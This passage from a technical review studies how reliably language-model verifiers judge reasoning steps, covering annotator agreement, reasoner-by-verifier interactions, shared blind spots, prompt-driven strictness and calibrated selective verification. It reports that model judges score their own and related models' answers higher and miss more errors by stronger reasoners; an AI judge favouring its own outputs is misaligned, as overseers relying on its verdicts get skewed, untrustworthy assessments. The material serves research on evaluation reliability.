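These rates don't show why people disagreed. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs written by language models. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. The paper infers that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, which assumes that every proof has one right verdict and that judges err independently. Agreement would also be about 90% if experts were evenly divided on a fifth of the proofs and always agreed on the rest.

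Better evidence comes from a coordinator who reviewed the disagreements as they came up. Most of them happened because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have helped. In the 2026 study *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses*, human graders also often disagreed because one of them had missed a mistake. Disagreements between the humans and a language model were more often about strictness, with the model finding the same mistake but taking off more marks. That strictness is a bias of the model and is not evidence about whether experts would disagree.

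Standards matter more when graders give partial credit. In *GTBench* (2026), experts graded proofs in graduate-level graph theory that models had written. On a chance-corrected scale like the one above, agreement between two of the experts was 0.77 for proofs written with one prompting method and 0.48 for proofs written with another. The paper attributes part of this to different readings of the boundaries for partial credit. In REVEAL, the most common complications in the 52 disputed logical steps were calculations or units (42%) and unclear references or standards (31%), and a step could have more than one complication.

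Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) compares labels from two language models on the steps of a system that searches for information before it answers. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer, but 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the models had to decide whether the text added anything new and useful. Reasoning steps were only a tenth of the sample, and the annotators were two models rather than a group of experts, but usefulness is harder to agree on than correctness. Annotators can also disagree on narrow questions. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) reports that agreement between human annotators varied widely even on whether the arithmetic in a step was right.

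When experts give a yes/no verdict on a mathematical step, much of their disagreement seems to come from missing things. Under Lail's model, this disagreement would count as aleatoric because more labels from the same experts would not remove it. Using more careful experts or showing each expert what the others had found would remove it.

### What a test on steps would need

A test of Lail's method on reasoning steps would need to collect several independent labels per step and keep them all. But many projects collect independent judgements and then merge them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions separately, discussed their differences and settled on one grade for each. The final grades are probably more accurate, but they don't show where the experts initially disagreed.

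Five labels per step would reveal much more than two. For example, they could help distinguish between the two explanations of the 90.4% agreement in the proof corpus. If every judge independently makes mistakes 5% of the time, five judges should split three to two on about 2% of proofs. If a fifth of the proofs divide experts evenly, five judges should split that way on 12% of all proofs.

Researchers would also have to separate oversights from differences in standards. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, uses a procedure that could help. Three annotators look for the first error, and if they disagree, they read one another's objections and decide whether to change their labels. An annotator who changes a label after reading an objection had probably missed something. Labels that still differ are more likely to reflect real disagreement. Researchers would need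 to keep the labels from both rounds to tell these cases apart. Annotators should also be able to say that they lack the expertise to judge a step, so that they don't have to guess.

The marking standard must also be clear, but it is hard to show that it is clear enough. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that revised its guidelines on about 50 pilot examples before five annotators labelled each item. The paper treats the remaining disagreement as real, partly because all five annotators chose different labels only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence, since an unclear rule would more often split annotators between two labels than across five. A stronger check would be for experts to mark the same steps under two written standards, one requiring only validity and the other also requiring full justification. If the aleatoric estimate measures what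 it should, it should be higher on steps where experts disagree under a given standard, and should fall when a clearer standard brings them into agreement.

The verifier also has to be much more familiar with some of the material than with the rest, or trust will again barely vary. School algebra and graduate graph theory might be different enough. Every step should start with the same number of labels, so that differences in label count can't explain the result. Lail asks for data in which familiarity varies, and for the comparison with the label-count rule to be fixed in advance.

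Such a test would take about 1,500 hours of grading, because one Hard2Verify solution took an average of 90 minutes and all 200 would need five independent gradings. Five labels would also give only a rough estimate of how experts split on any single step. If the full pool would split 80 to 20, the split among five experts will differ from it by an average of 0.26 on the Manhattan scale, more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's error on ChaosNLI. Researchers would have to average the results over many steps or collect dozens of labels for each step in a small set. Starting with REVEAL would take less work because it already has five labels per step. Researchers could reveal two and score the predictions on the other three, although REVEAL's questions are not mathematical and its solutions come from models that are several years old.

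## When a verifier's mistakes depend on the reasoner

Entropy and trust describe how sure a verifier is about a given solution. They don't show whether the verifier would be as reliable on a different reasoner's solution. Researchers can test this with a crossed design, in which several reasoners answer the same items repeatedly and several verifiers score every answer.

An item that gets low scores from every verifier, whichever reasoner answers it, is hard. A verifier that gives low scores to everything is strict. But a verifier may also give low scores to one reasoner's answers that the other verifiers score highly, in which case the score depends on the pairing of reasoner and verifier. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, assigns each of these patterns a share of the total variance, called a variance component.

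Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies the theory to language models by writing each score X as

X = μ + s + i + j + (si) + (sj) + (ij) + (sij) + e.

Here μ is the overall mean, and s, i and j are the separate effects of the reasoner, the item and the verifier. The terms in brackets are interactions, which cover what the separate effects don't explain, and e is the change when the same verifier scores the same answer again. The reasoner-by-verifier interaction, (sj), matters most for this section. If it is zero, a developer can measure a verifier's strictness once and correct for it on any reasoner's work, but if it is large, no single correction will work for every reasoner.

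### Two reasoners and two verifiers

In March 2026, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat tasks. The same five models then scored every answer from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for two of them:

| Answers by | Scored by Qwen2.5-7B | Scored by GPT-5.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.67 | 8.29 |
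| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.02 | 6.09 | 7.06 |
| Average | 7.97 | 7.38 | 7.67 |

GPT's answers score an average of 0.62 above the overall mean of 7.67, and the scores Qwen gives as a verifier average 0.29 above it. If only these two effects mattered, Qwen would give GPT's answers 7.67 + 0.62 + 0.29, or 8.58. It gave them 7.91, which is 0.67 lower. Each verifier scored its own answers 0.67 higher than the separate effects predict, and the other model's answers 0.67 lower.

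The interaction is therefore larger than either separate effect, and which verifier is stricter depends on the reasoner. GPT is nearly two points harsher than Qwen on Qwen's answers but 0.76 points more generous on its own. We can't tell why from these four numbers. GPT may favour its own style, or it may detect faults in Qwen's answers that Qwen misses.

### Why one score per answer is not enough

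Suppose the four numbers were single scores for one question instead of averages over 80. We would use them to calculate the overall mean, the reasoner effect, the verifier effect and the leftover 0.67. Those four quantities fit any four scores perfectly, so we could not estimate the noise from these scores.

Scoring the same four answers again would help distinguish a real interaction from noise. If the second set of scores looked like the first, the 0.67 would be a real interaction. If GPT's answers instead got 8.6 and 8.0 and Qwen's got 7.3 and 6.8, the scores would match the separate effects, and the leftover from the first run would look like noise.

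Adding questions can partly replace the repeated scoring. A verifier's bias towards a reasoner recurs across questions, so it shows up in averages like those in the table. But adding questions can't separate a verifier's reaction to one particular answer, the term (sij), from noise, and anyone who wants to know why a verifier doubts a particular step needs to separate the two.

For this reason, Anand had each verifier score every answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the originals, so the noise appeared to be zero. But the service that passed requests to the models was returning stored responses. The same fault would make a step verifier look perfectly consistent over ten sampled rationales.

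His main experiment collected only one answer from each reasoner to each item, so it can't separate a reasoner's luck on one attempt from its ability on that item. Zhu and colleagues collected several answers per question but had each verifier score an answer only once. Separating all the sources of uncertainty would require one experiment that repeats both the answers and the scoring.

### How much of the variation comes from the verifier

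Zhu and colleagues analysed each reasoner separately. Each one answered every question ten times, and five verifiers scored each answer, which gave 4,000 scores per reasoner. The variance components for two of the reasoners were:

| Component | Qwen2.5-7B's answers | GPT-5.2's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | 0.634 |
| Reasoner's run | 0.266 | 0.076 |
| Verifier | 0.947 | 0.339 |
| Remainder | 1.486 | 0.564 |

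For both reasoners, changing the verifier affected the score more than rerunning the reasoner. With Qwen's answers, the standard deviation was about 1 point between verifiers and half a point between runs.

The figures for the reasoner's run are probably too low. To estimate them, the team took the variation between answers to the same question and subtracted the remainder. But the remainder includes each verifier's reactions to particular questions (the question-by-verifier interaction), which don't contribute to the variation between answers, so the method subtracts too much. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the result was negative, and the team set it to zero. If the remainder consisted entirely of this interaction, the true run component would be about 0.56 for Qwen and 0.19 for GPT, still below the verifier component for both. With ten answers per question, the team could have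 estimated the interaction separately.

The verifier component was nearly three times as large for Qwen's answers as for GPT's. If each verifier were equally strict with every reasoner, the component would be the same for all of them. As a verifier, Qwen scored GPT's answers 0.81 below the panel's average and its own 0.89 above it. In the published averages for all 25 pairings, the verifier component averages 0.53 over the five reasoners. About 0.32 of this comes from differences in strictness that apply to every reasoner, and 0.21 from differences that depend on the reasoner.

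Extra questions don't reduce a verifier's bias. Suppose a developer estimates the quality of Qwen's answers from one answer to each of the 80 questions, with one verifier picked at random. The question, run and remainder components each shrink by a factor of 80, but the verifier component stays at 0.947 and makes up 96% of the variance. The team's remedy, also called CyclicJudge, rotates the verifiers so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With five scores per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of trials, compared with 51% for a single verifier.

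Rotation improves an average over a benchmark, so it doesn't help when one verifier scores one step. These components also describe chat answers, where a low score can reflect taste. A score of 6 for a chat answer doesn't show which sentence lowered it, or whether the verifier found a mistake.

Anand shows what the interaction costs when someone uses a single verifier to compare reasoners. Reliability here is the share of the variance in the reasoners' average scores that comes from real differences between them. As the number of items grows, it approaches

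σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sj)),

because averaging over items removes everything except the reasoner effect and the reasoner-by-verifier interaction. For six recent verifiers scoring MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, the limit was 0.80. In a smaller test with four verifiers and 11 systems, where the verifiers chose the better of two answers instead, it was 0.99. The verifiers may therefore have disagreed more about how to use the scale than about which answers were better. Step verifiers that output probabilities could have the same problem.

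### Errors by stronger reasoners are harder to catch

Verifiers' mistakes are easier to measure on mathematics problems with known answers, because each verdict is either right or wrong. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 reasoners, using the same 15 models in both roles. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. All date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models perform better. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics and others in general knowledge and logical reasoning.

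Each reasoner answered every problem 64 times. A simple comparison would be unfair, because a weak reasoner fails on easy problems while a strong one fails mainly on hard ones. To measure how often a verifier detected wrong answers, the team therefore used only problems that every reasoner got wrong at least once. To measure how often it accepted right answers, they used only problems that every reasoner got right at least once.

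Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of right answers, whichever reasoner wrote them, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest reasoners. How often they rejected wrong answers depended much more on the reasoner. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The same trend held in all three subjects and for nearly all the verifiers. Two verifiers that reason at length, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, also caught fewer errors by stronger reasoners.

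Imperfect answer-checking could account for part of the fall. If the software that compares answers wrongly rejects 1% of correct ones, about 8% of the answers it marks wrong would be correct for a reasoner that is right 90% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a reasoner that is right 40% of the time. A verifier that accepted these correct answers would be scored as wrong. But this effect is too small to explain a fall from 68% to 17%, because at least three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers would have to be correct. The team also rechecked failed answers with other software and two language models.

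A more likely cause is the kind of mistake the reasoner makes. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors such as bad arithmetic, and missing final answers. These were less common in wrong answers from stronger reasoners. In the examples they examined, a strong reasoner might miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so every later step agreed with the mistake.

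The meaning of a verdict therefore depends on which reasoner wrote the solution. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 90% of right answers from both reasoners and rejects wrong ones at the rates above, and that the weak reasoner is right 40% of the time and the strong one 80%. Acceptance then raises the chance that an answer is right from 40% to 65% for the weak reasoner, but only from 80% to 81% for the strong one. The verifier's rejections are correct 91% of the time for the weak reasoner and 30% for the strong one.

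Because the verifier's error rate changes with the reasoner, a developer has to measure it for each pairing, rather than measure the reasoner's and verifier's error rates separately and then combine them. A verifier calibrated on one reasoner's solutions may become overconfident when the developer upgrades the reasoner, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

Upgrading the verifier as well may not solve the problem. The team compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters that discard bad solutions. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the reasoners got stronger, because both verifiers missed a larger share of the errors. Weak reasoners gained the most from filtering. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B's before GPT-4o filtered their solutions and 2.5 points below afterwards.

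False alarms depended more on the problem than on the reasoner, with verifiers rejecting a larger share of right answers on harder problems. The team attributes this to verifiers often solving the problem themselves and rejecting any answer that differs from their own. When GPT-4o rejected right answers to hard problems, GPT-4.1 mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own working 39.1% of the time. To know how much these mistakes matter, we would need the same figure for right answers that GPT-4o accepted.

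The tests count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. If a verifier rejects a solution for an invalid step that doesn't change the answer, like the division by x, the tests therefore count the rejection as a false alarm. Because the verdicts apply to whole solutions, the figures also don't show how a reasoner's strength affects a verifier's ability to detect errors in individual steps.

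### Mistakes that every run repeats

If the reasoner and all the verifiers share a systematic error, such as dividing by x without checking for zero, neither entropy nor disagreement within an ensemble reveals it. Even a fully crossed design would not help, because every verifier approves the step on every run and the mistake becomes part of the overall mean. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their reference score, which is the panel's own average.

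A misconception shared with the reasoner can make a verifier less accurate than random guessing. Suppose a hard multiple-choice question has three options, and A is right but the verifier always arrives at B. It rejects every right answer and accepts every answer of B. If the reasoner's wrong answers are evenly split between B and C, the verifier's accuracy is 0% on right answers and 50% on wrong ones, for an average of 25%. If the reasoner also tends to choose B, the verifier catches fewer of the wrong answers. *Variation in Verification* reports average accuracies below 50% on its hardest logical questions and attributes them to this kind of matching.

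Adding verifiers doesn't help with shared mistakes. Suppose five verifiers each miss 20% of invalid steps. If their misses are independent, all five miss only 0.03% of invalid steps. But if half of each verifier's misses are on steps that all five miss, those shared misses make up 10% of invalid steps. A sixth verifier that makes the same mistakes wouldn't catch any of them.

Repeated runs of a single verifier show a similar pattern. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou and colleagues had verifiers check each Hard2Verify solution several times and took a majority vote on where the first error was. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, eight votes raised the share of flawed solutions with a correctly located error only from 18.0% to 18.8%, but raised the share of sound solutions it passed from 78.6% to 92.1%. FARE-20B, a model trained specifically to evaluate answers, went from 28.5%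 to 28.3% on flawed solutions and from 76.2% to 87.3% on sound ones.

These results suggest that many false alarms change from run to run, while missed errors tend to recur. But the voting rule exaggerates the difference, because runs that raise a false alarm may split their votes among different steps, while runs that pass a solution all vote for the same verdict. The results also don't show whether a minority of runs found the errors that the majority missed. If they did, disagreement among the runs would be a useful warning. But on the easier ProcessBench problems, taking four votes raised the share of errors that Qwen3-8B located in its ordinary mode by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

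A missing premise or step can be hard to notice because nothing on the page is false. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in explanations of moral judgements about pictures. They showed each of 800 people one explanation and asked whether its reasoning contained a mistake. People reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing premise or step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the explanations that had none. Models given the same task were also much worse at detecting omissions than the other two kinds of error. Omissions were the most common error in models' unaltered reasoning too.

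Moral judgements are very different from algebra, but the lost solution x = 0 is also an omission. The study also found that people's odds of reporting an error were roughly 40% lower when the wording was confident than when it was neutral. A reasoner's wording can therefore change how many mistakes a human checker misses, even when the mistakes stay the same.

### Do models favour themselves and their relatives?

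Shared blind spots seem most likely when the reasoner and the verifier are the same model or come from the same family. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues which found that models too readily accept their own solutions and those of related models. That could explain part of the low detection rate when Qwen2.5-72B checked Qwen3-32B, but not the whole trend, which also appeared with verifiers from other families.

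Anand found that five open verifier models disagreed 2.17 times as much with models from other families as with models from their own, after he adjusted for differences in how they used the scale. He also tested one model through two providers. The two copies disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct recent models did, so a second copy adds almost no independent evidence.

Members of a family may agree because their verdicts are correct, so their agreement doesn't prove that they share mistakes. Comparing them with human experts is more informative. On a set of article summaries, Anand went from one verifier and 10 articles to nine verifiers and 50 articles. The reliability of the scores rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but their rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and then levelled off. The scores were becoming stable but still differed from the experts'.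 The summaries are an old test and the experts could be biased too, so the remaining gap may not all be verifier error.

The MT-Bench averages in *CyclicJudge* show signs of self-preference. Each of the five models scored its own answers 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than the separate effects of reasoner and verifier predict. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest excess, but it scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 and gave Gemini's answers the same 8.02 as its own. Qwen seems to have been unable to tell good answers from bad ones, which would make it look generous to the weakest model, whichever that was. The evidence of self-preference is stronger for GPT-5.2, which gave its own answers 8.67 and the next-best model's 8.20, although the full panel put Gemini slightly ahead of GPT.

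Self-preference explains 0.8% to 4.8% of the reasoner-by-verifier variance in Anand's data, and he calls it real but small. But at most three of the 42 systems each verifier scored used the verifier's own model, so even a strong preference would add little to the total variance. When a developer has a model check its own reasoning, self-preference could affect every verdict, so the size of the bias in those cases matters more than its share of the variance.

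None of these experiments measured how often two models accept the same invalid step in a mathematical solution. The 26 disputed proofs described earlier come closer, but some of their labels may be wrong. A better test would use steps that several experts had confirmed to be invalid, and compare how often pairs of verifiers accept the same step with how often they would if their errors were independent. Running it separately for pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families would show how much using a different family reduces the correlation between errors.

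### Strictness and the prompt

A verifier can also make mistakes because it is generally too ready to accept steps, which makes it miss errors, or too ready to reject them, which makes it raise false alarms. Zhou and colleagues call this tendency strictness. Two verifiers with the same mathematical ability may differ only in how strict they are.

The wording of the prompt can move that line a long way. The team compared a basic prompt with prompts that told the verifier to be more critical, using a different critical prompt for each benchmark:

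| Verifier and problems | Sound solutions rejected, basic prompt | Sound solutions rejected, critical prompt | Errors located, basic prompt | Errors located, critical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, OlympiadBench | 21.2% | 50.4% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench | 23.9% | 22.1% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, Hard2Verify | 6.0% | 21.4% | 12.8% | 18.0% |

With the critical prompt, Qwen3-1.7B raised more than twice as many false alarms and located only a few more errors. The larger Qwen3-8B, checking the same problems, raised slightly fewer false alarms and located slightly more errors. But when Qwen3-8B checked harder problems in its thinking mode, with that benchmark's critical prompt, it again located more errors at the expense of more false alarms. A prompt that suits one verifier and one set of problems may therefore suit another poorly, and the team found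 that their critical prompts did not transfer well between benchmarks.

In the OlympiadBench tests, the verifiers always wrote their most likely text, so random variation between runs can't account for the difference between prompts. A developer who ran Qwen3-1.7B with only one of the prompts would have seen a stable verdict and no sign that different wording would reverse it. Sampling ten rationales from the same prompt would not reveal the prompt's effect either. A crossed design would need to treat the prompt as a separate factor, with every verifier scoring every answer under several prompts.

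Prompts can also change how much verifiers disagree with one another. Anand first had verifiers score MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5 with general instructions. He then switched to the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and, for some questions, reference answers. On the same material, the share of the variance due to differences between reasoners rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the number of verifiers needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Because he changed the instructions, the scale and the use of reference answers together, we can't tell which of them mattered. A reference answer also gives the verifier new information, so it could reduce the verifier's ignorance as well as clarify the scoring standard.

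Strictness also varies with the task. In *CyclicJudge*, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five verifiers on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a set of simulated mental-health conversations. Subtracting the leniency measured on MT-Bench from its MindEval scores would have made them less accurate.

Making a verifier stricter on every solution tends to reduce missed errors but increase false alarms. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by adjusting strictness for each solution. Before the verifier writes anything, a small network uses the verifier's internal state to estimate whether the solution is correct. The method then pushes the verifier towards strictness or leniency, as described earlier, depending on that estimate. With FARE-20B on Hard2Verify, the share of errors located rose from 28.5% to 37.3%, and the share of sound solutions accepted rose from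 76.2% to 81.0%. The percentages are consistent with 158 flawed solutions and 42 sound ones, in which case the second gain is only two solutions.

The improvement on flawed solutions is more interesting, because majority voting had produced none. FARE-20B's internal state apparently contains information about errors that most of its verdicts miss, so a mistake may be detectable there even when the verdicts show no uncertainty. But extracting this information required training the small network on labelled solutions. Those labels came from an automatic process that used other verifiers, so errors that those verifiers also miss could go undetected.

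## Choosing what to do with a doubtful verdict

When a verifier returns a doubtful verdict on a step, a developer can accept the step anyway, discard it, check it again or ask a person. Each action reduces some kinds of doubt and leaves the others unchanged.

| Action | Doubt it can reduce | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the verdict | None | The verdict is wrong and the mistake is expensive |
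| Discard the step and have the reasoner write another | A low chance of success from this prefix | The problem is hard whichever step comes next |
| Run the verifier again | Variation between runs | Every run repeats the same mistake, or the runs split evenly |
| Use a stronger verifier | The verifier's lack of knowledge | The stronger verifier has the same blind spot, or the standard is unsettled |
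| Ask an expert | Lack of knowledge, including mistakes that models share | Experts disagree about the step |
| Clarify the problem or the standard | Ambiguity and differing standards | The verifier can't follow the mathematics |
| Reduce the reward in training | None, but it limits the damage from a wrong score | The score was right, so the reasoner learns less |

Zhou and colleagues found that voting over repeated runs took four to seven times as much computation as a single run with adjusted strictness, for similar accuracy. They also cite evidence that bigger verifiers aren't always stronger, since Qwen3 models beat the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

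### Two steps that both score 0.5

Suppose a verifier estimates the probability of success and gives two steps an average score of 0.5 each. For step A, every run of the verifier returns 0.5, and the reasoner fails in half of its continuations. For step B, half of the runs return 0.9 and half return 0.1. One of these two values is correct, and both are equally likely.

A wrong final answer carries a penalty of 10. Discarding the step and writing another carries a penalty of 1, and the reasoner succeeds 70% of the time from the new step. Calling a stronger verifier carries a penalty of 0.5 and reveals the true success rate.

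| Action | Expected cost, step A | Expected cost, step B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the step | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Discard it and write another | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Call the stronger verifier, then keep or discard | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Discarding is the best action for step A. The stronger verifier would only confirm the verdict of 0.5, so calling it would add a loss of 0.5 for no benefit. The call is worth making for step B. Half of the time the developer then keeps the step, with an expected loss of 1, and otherwise discards it, with a loss of 4. The average loss is 2.5, or 3 including the call.

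Running the original verifier again would not help with either step. More runs can settle an eight-to-two split, but they won't produce a reliable majority if the verifier is equally likely to return either verdict.

The advice for step A holds only if the reasoner can write a better step. If the problem is so hard that a new step would also succeed only half the time, the expected loss is 6 for discarding the step and 5 for keeping it. A new step is worth writing only if it would succeed more than 60% of the time. The advice for step B holds only if the stronger verifier would be right about the step more than three times in four. A verifier from the same family, with the same gaps, may not be that accurate.

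### When the source stops mattering

With different prices, the developer can do equally well without knowing where the doubt came from. If the stronger verifier costs more than 1.5 per call, discarding is the best action for both steps. If it is free, the developer may as well call it every time. Keeping both steps is cheapest if a wrong answer costs less than about 3.3 instead of 10, or if a new step costs more than 5, perhaps because the reasoner would have to restart a long proof.

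In general, write L(a, s) for the expected cost of action a when the doubt comes from source s. Knowing the source is worth

V = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ L(a, s)],

where the averages run over the sources. The left-hand term is the cost of the best single policy for every doubtful step, and the right-hand term is the cost of choosing the best action for each source. V is zero whenever one action is best for all of them, so separating the sources has value only if it changes the action.

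If steps like A and B are equally common, the best single policy at the original prices is to call the stronger verifier every time, which costs 3.75 on average. Knowing the source lowers that to 3.50, so V is 0.25, or half the price of one call. Diagnosing the source with ten sampled rationales can easily cost more than that, and then it is cheaper to send every doubtful step to the stronger verifier. Raising the price of a call to 0.75 brings V to its maximum of only 0.375.

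Lail's simulations in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* show that the same condition applies when the action is to buy expert labels. When 2,000 simulated items differed only in how many labels they already had, choosing items by total uncertainty fell 34.8 percentage points short of the best possible reduction in error. When all the items had the same number of labels and the same trust, separating the two kinds of uncertainty did not help. Lail drew the simulated items from his own model, so the 34.8-point gap does not predict the gap on real data. On ChaosNLI, simply counting labels worked as well as separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

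### Acting only on the confident verdicts

The most common policy, selective verification, doesn't depend on the source of the uncertainty. A developer picks a threshold, acts on the verdicts whose uncertainty is below it, and sets the rest aside, as Ye and colleagues did with the steps from PRM800K. A stricter threshold usually means fewer errors among the verdicts kept but lower coverage, which is the share of verdicts kept.

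*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured this trade-off for models that judge which of two chat answers people would prefer. The table shows coverage on MT-Bench for two judge models from 2024.

| Allowed error rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

Without a threshold, the Llama model disagrees with people on about 23% of the pairs. Lowering that to 10% means setting aside nearly half of its verdicts, and lowering it to 5% leaves almost none. No threshold can remove the mistakes a judge makes with complete confidence, so those mistakes limit how low the error rate can go.

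The test on PRM800K suggested that total uncertainty is good enough for setting the threshold. The source of the uncertainty matters for verdicts that don't meet the threshold, because someone has to choose whether to use a stronger verifier, ask an expert or write a clearer standard.

### How to choose the threshold

If a developer picks the loosest threshold that gives at most 10% errors on a set of labelled examples, the true error rate will often be above 10%, because the rate on those examples is partly luck.

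Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, add a margin for sampling error. They start with a strict threshold on a labelled calibration set and count the errors among the accepted verdicts. From this count they calculate an upper bound that the true error rate exceeds with probability at most δ. They then loosen the threshold as long as the bound stays at or below the target α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge will agree with the human majority on at least 1 − α of the cases it accepts.

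With α and δ both at 0.1, a threshold that accepts 100 calibration verdicts passes if at most 5 of them are wrong. If 10 are wrong, the upper bound is about 15%.

When a judge is not confident enough, the method passes the case to a stronger, more expensive judge. The team used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo, all now out of date, and calibrated each judge only on the cases that earlier judges had passed to it. To measure confidence, they prompted a judge five times with different examples of human preferences, as if simulating five annotators, and averaged the probabilities.

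On 5,200 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade covered 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the 90% that δ = 0.1 guarantees. GPT-4-turbo judged only 17.5% of the covered pairs. When the threshold included no margin for sampling error, the cascade met the target in only 54% of the splits.

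Whether the cascade saves money depends on how the developer measures confidence. With five simulated annotators, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much and still covered 60.9% of the pairs.

The cascade calls a stronger model whenever a verdict is unconfident, so it treats all doubt as a lack of knowledge. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human judgements on each of 600 pairs, some of which the cascade had left undecided. On the undecided pairs, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the pairs the cascade judged. Annotators who tossed coins would average about 70%, so 81.5% is weaker agreement than it sounds. People therefore really differ on some of the undecided pairs, and a stronger judge cannot settle those.

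### A weaker promise that accepts more

SCOPE is designed to keep the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge accepts at or below α, on average across repeated draws of the calibration and test data. With an unlucky calibration set, the share can exceed α. Because the guarantee covers only the average, SCOPE can allow more errors during calibration. Each accepted verdict adds 1 − α to a running total if it is wrong and subtracts α if it is right, and a threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower. With α = 0.1, 100 accepted verdicts may include 9 errors, compared with 5 under the method in *Trust or Escalate*.

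To measure uncertainty, Badshah and colleagues run the judge twice on each pair of answers, swapping their order, and calculate the entropy of the average probability. A judge that always favors whichever answer comes first will average near 0.5 and abstain. At α = 0.1, the error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three benchmarks.

SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler threshold rule. SCOPE measured uncertainty by reading each pair in both orders, while the simpler rule used the probability from a single reading. This difference explains the gain, because with the same measure the simpler rule would accept at least as many verdicts as SCOPE, since its condition is looser.

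The theorem behind SCOPE assumes only that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one pool. That assumption can't be enough to guarantee the error rate. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time and its uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes. Whatever the threshold, 12% of the accepted verdicts will be wrong on average. But there is a 28% chance that the ten calibration verdicts with the lowest uncertainty are all correct, which is enough to pass at α = 0.1. SCOPE would then accept verdicts with an error rate above the guaranteed 10%. The method worked in the experiments because the uncertainty did predict mistakes, and a developer should check that it does before relying on the theorem.

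### Why new kinds of problem break the guarantee

Both methods use the calibration set to estimate how often confident verdicts are wrong, and assume that this rate will stay the same. Suppose a developer calibrates a step verifier on school algebra, where 5% of its confident verdicts are wrong. The verifier is then used on graph theory as well, where 40% of its confident verdicts are wrong. If graph theory makes up 30% of the confident verdicts, the overall error rate among them is 15.5%. The threshold hasn't changed, and nothing in the verifier's output shows that the guarantee no longer holds.

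Changing the reasoner can cause the same problem. In the crossed tests of 15 verifiers and 15 reasoners, verifiers missed a larger share of the errors made by stronger reasoners. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of the splits, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. But they divided the chatbots at random, so both sets probably included weak and strong ones, and the questions were of the same kind. Calibrating on last year's reasoners and checking this year's would be a harder test.

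The remedy is to collect a new calibration set from the new kind of problem. At α = δ = 0.1, the set must include at least 22 accepted verdicts, even if all of them are correct.

Calibrating a step verifier is also harder because steps from one solution are not independent. If the verifier misunderstands a problem, it may misjudge six steps in a row, and the upper bound in *Trust or Escalate* would treat those as six independent trials. Calibrating on one randomly chosen step per solution avoids this but requires more solutions. SCOPE's uncertainty measure doesn't transfer directly, since a single step has no second answer to swap it with, and Badshah and colleagues leave judgements of single answers to future work.

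### Choosing which steps to label

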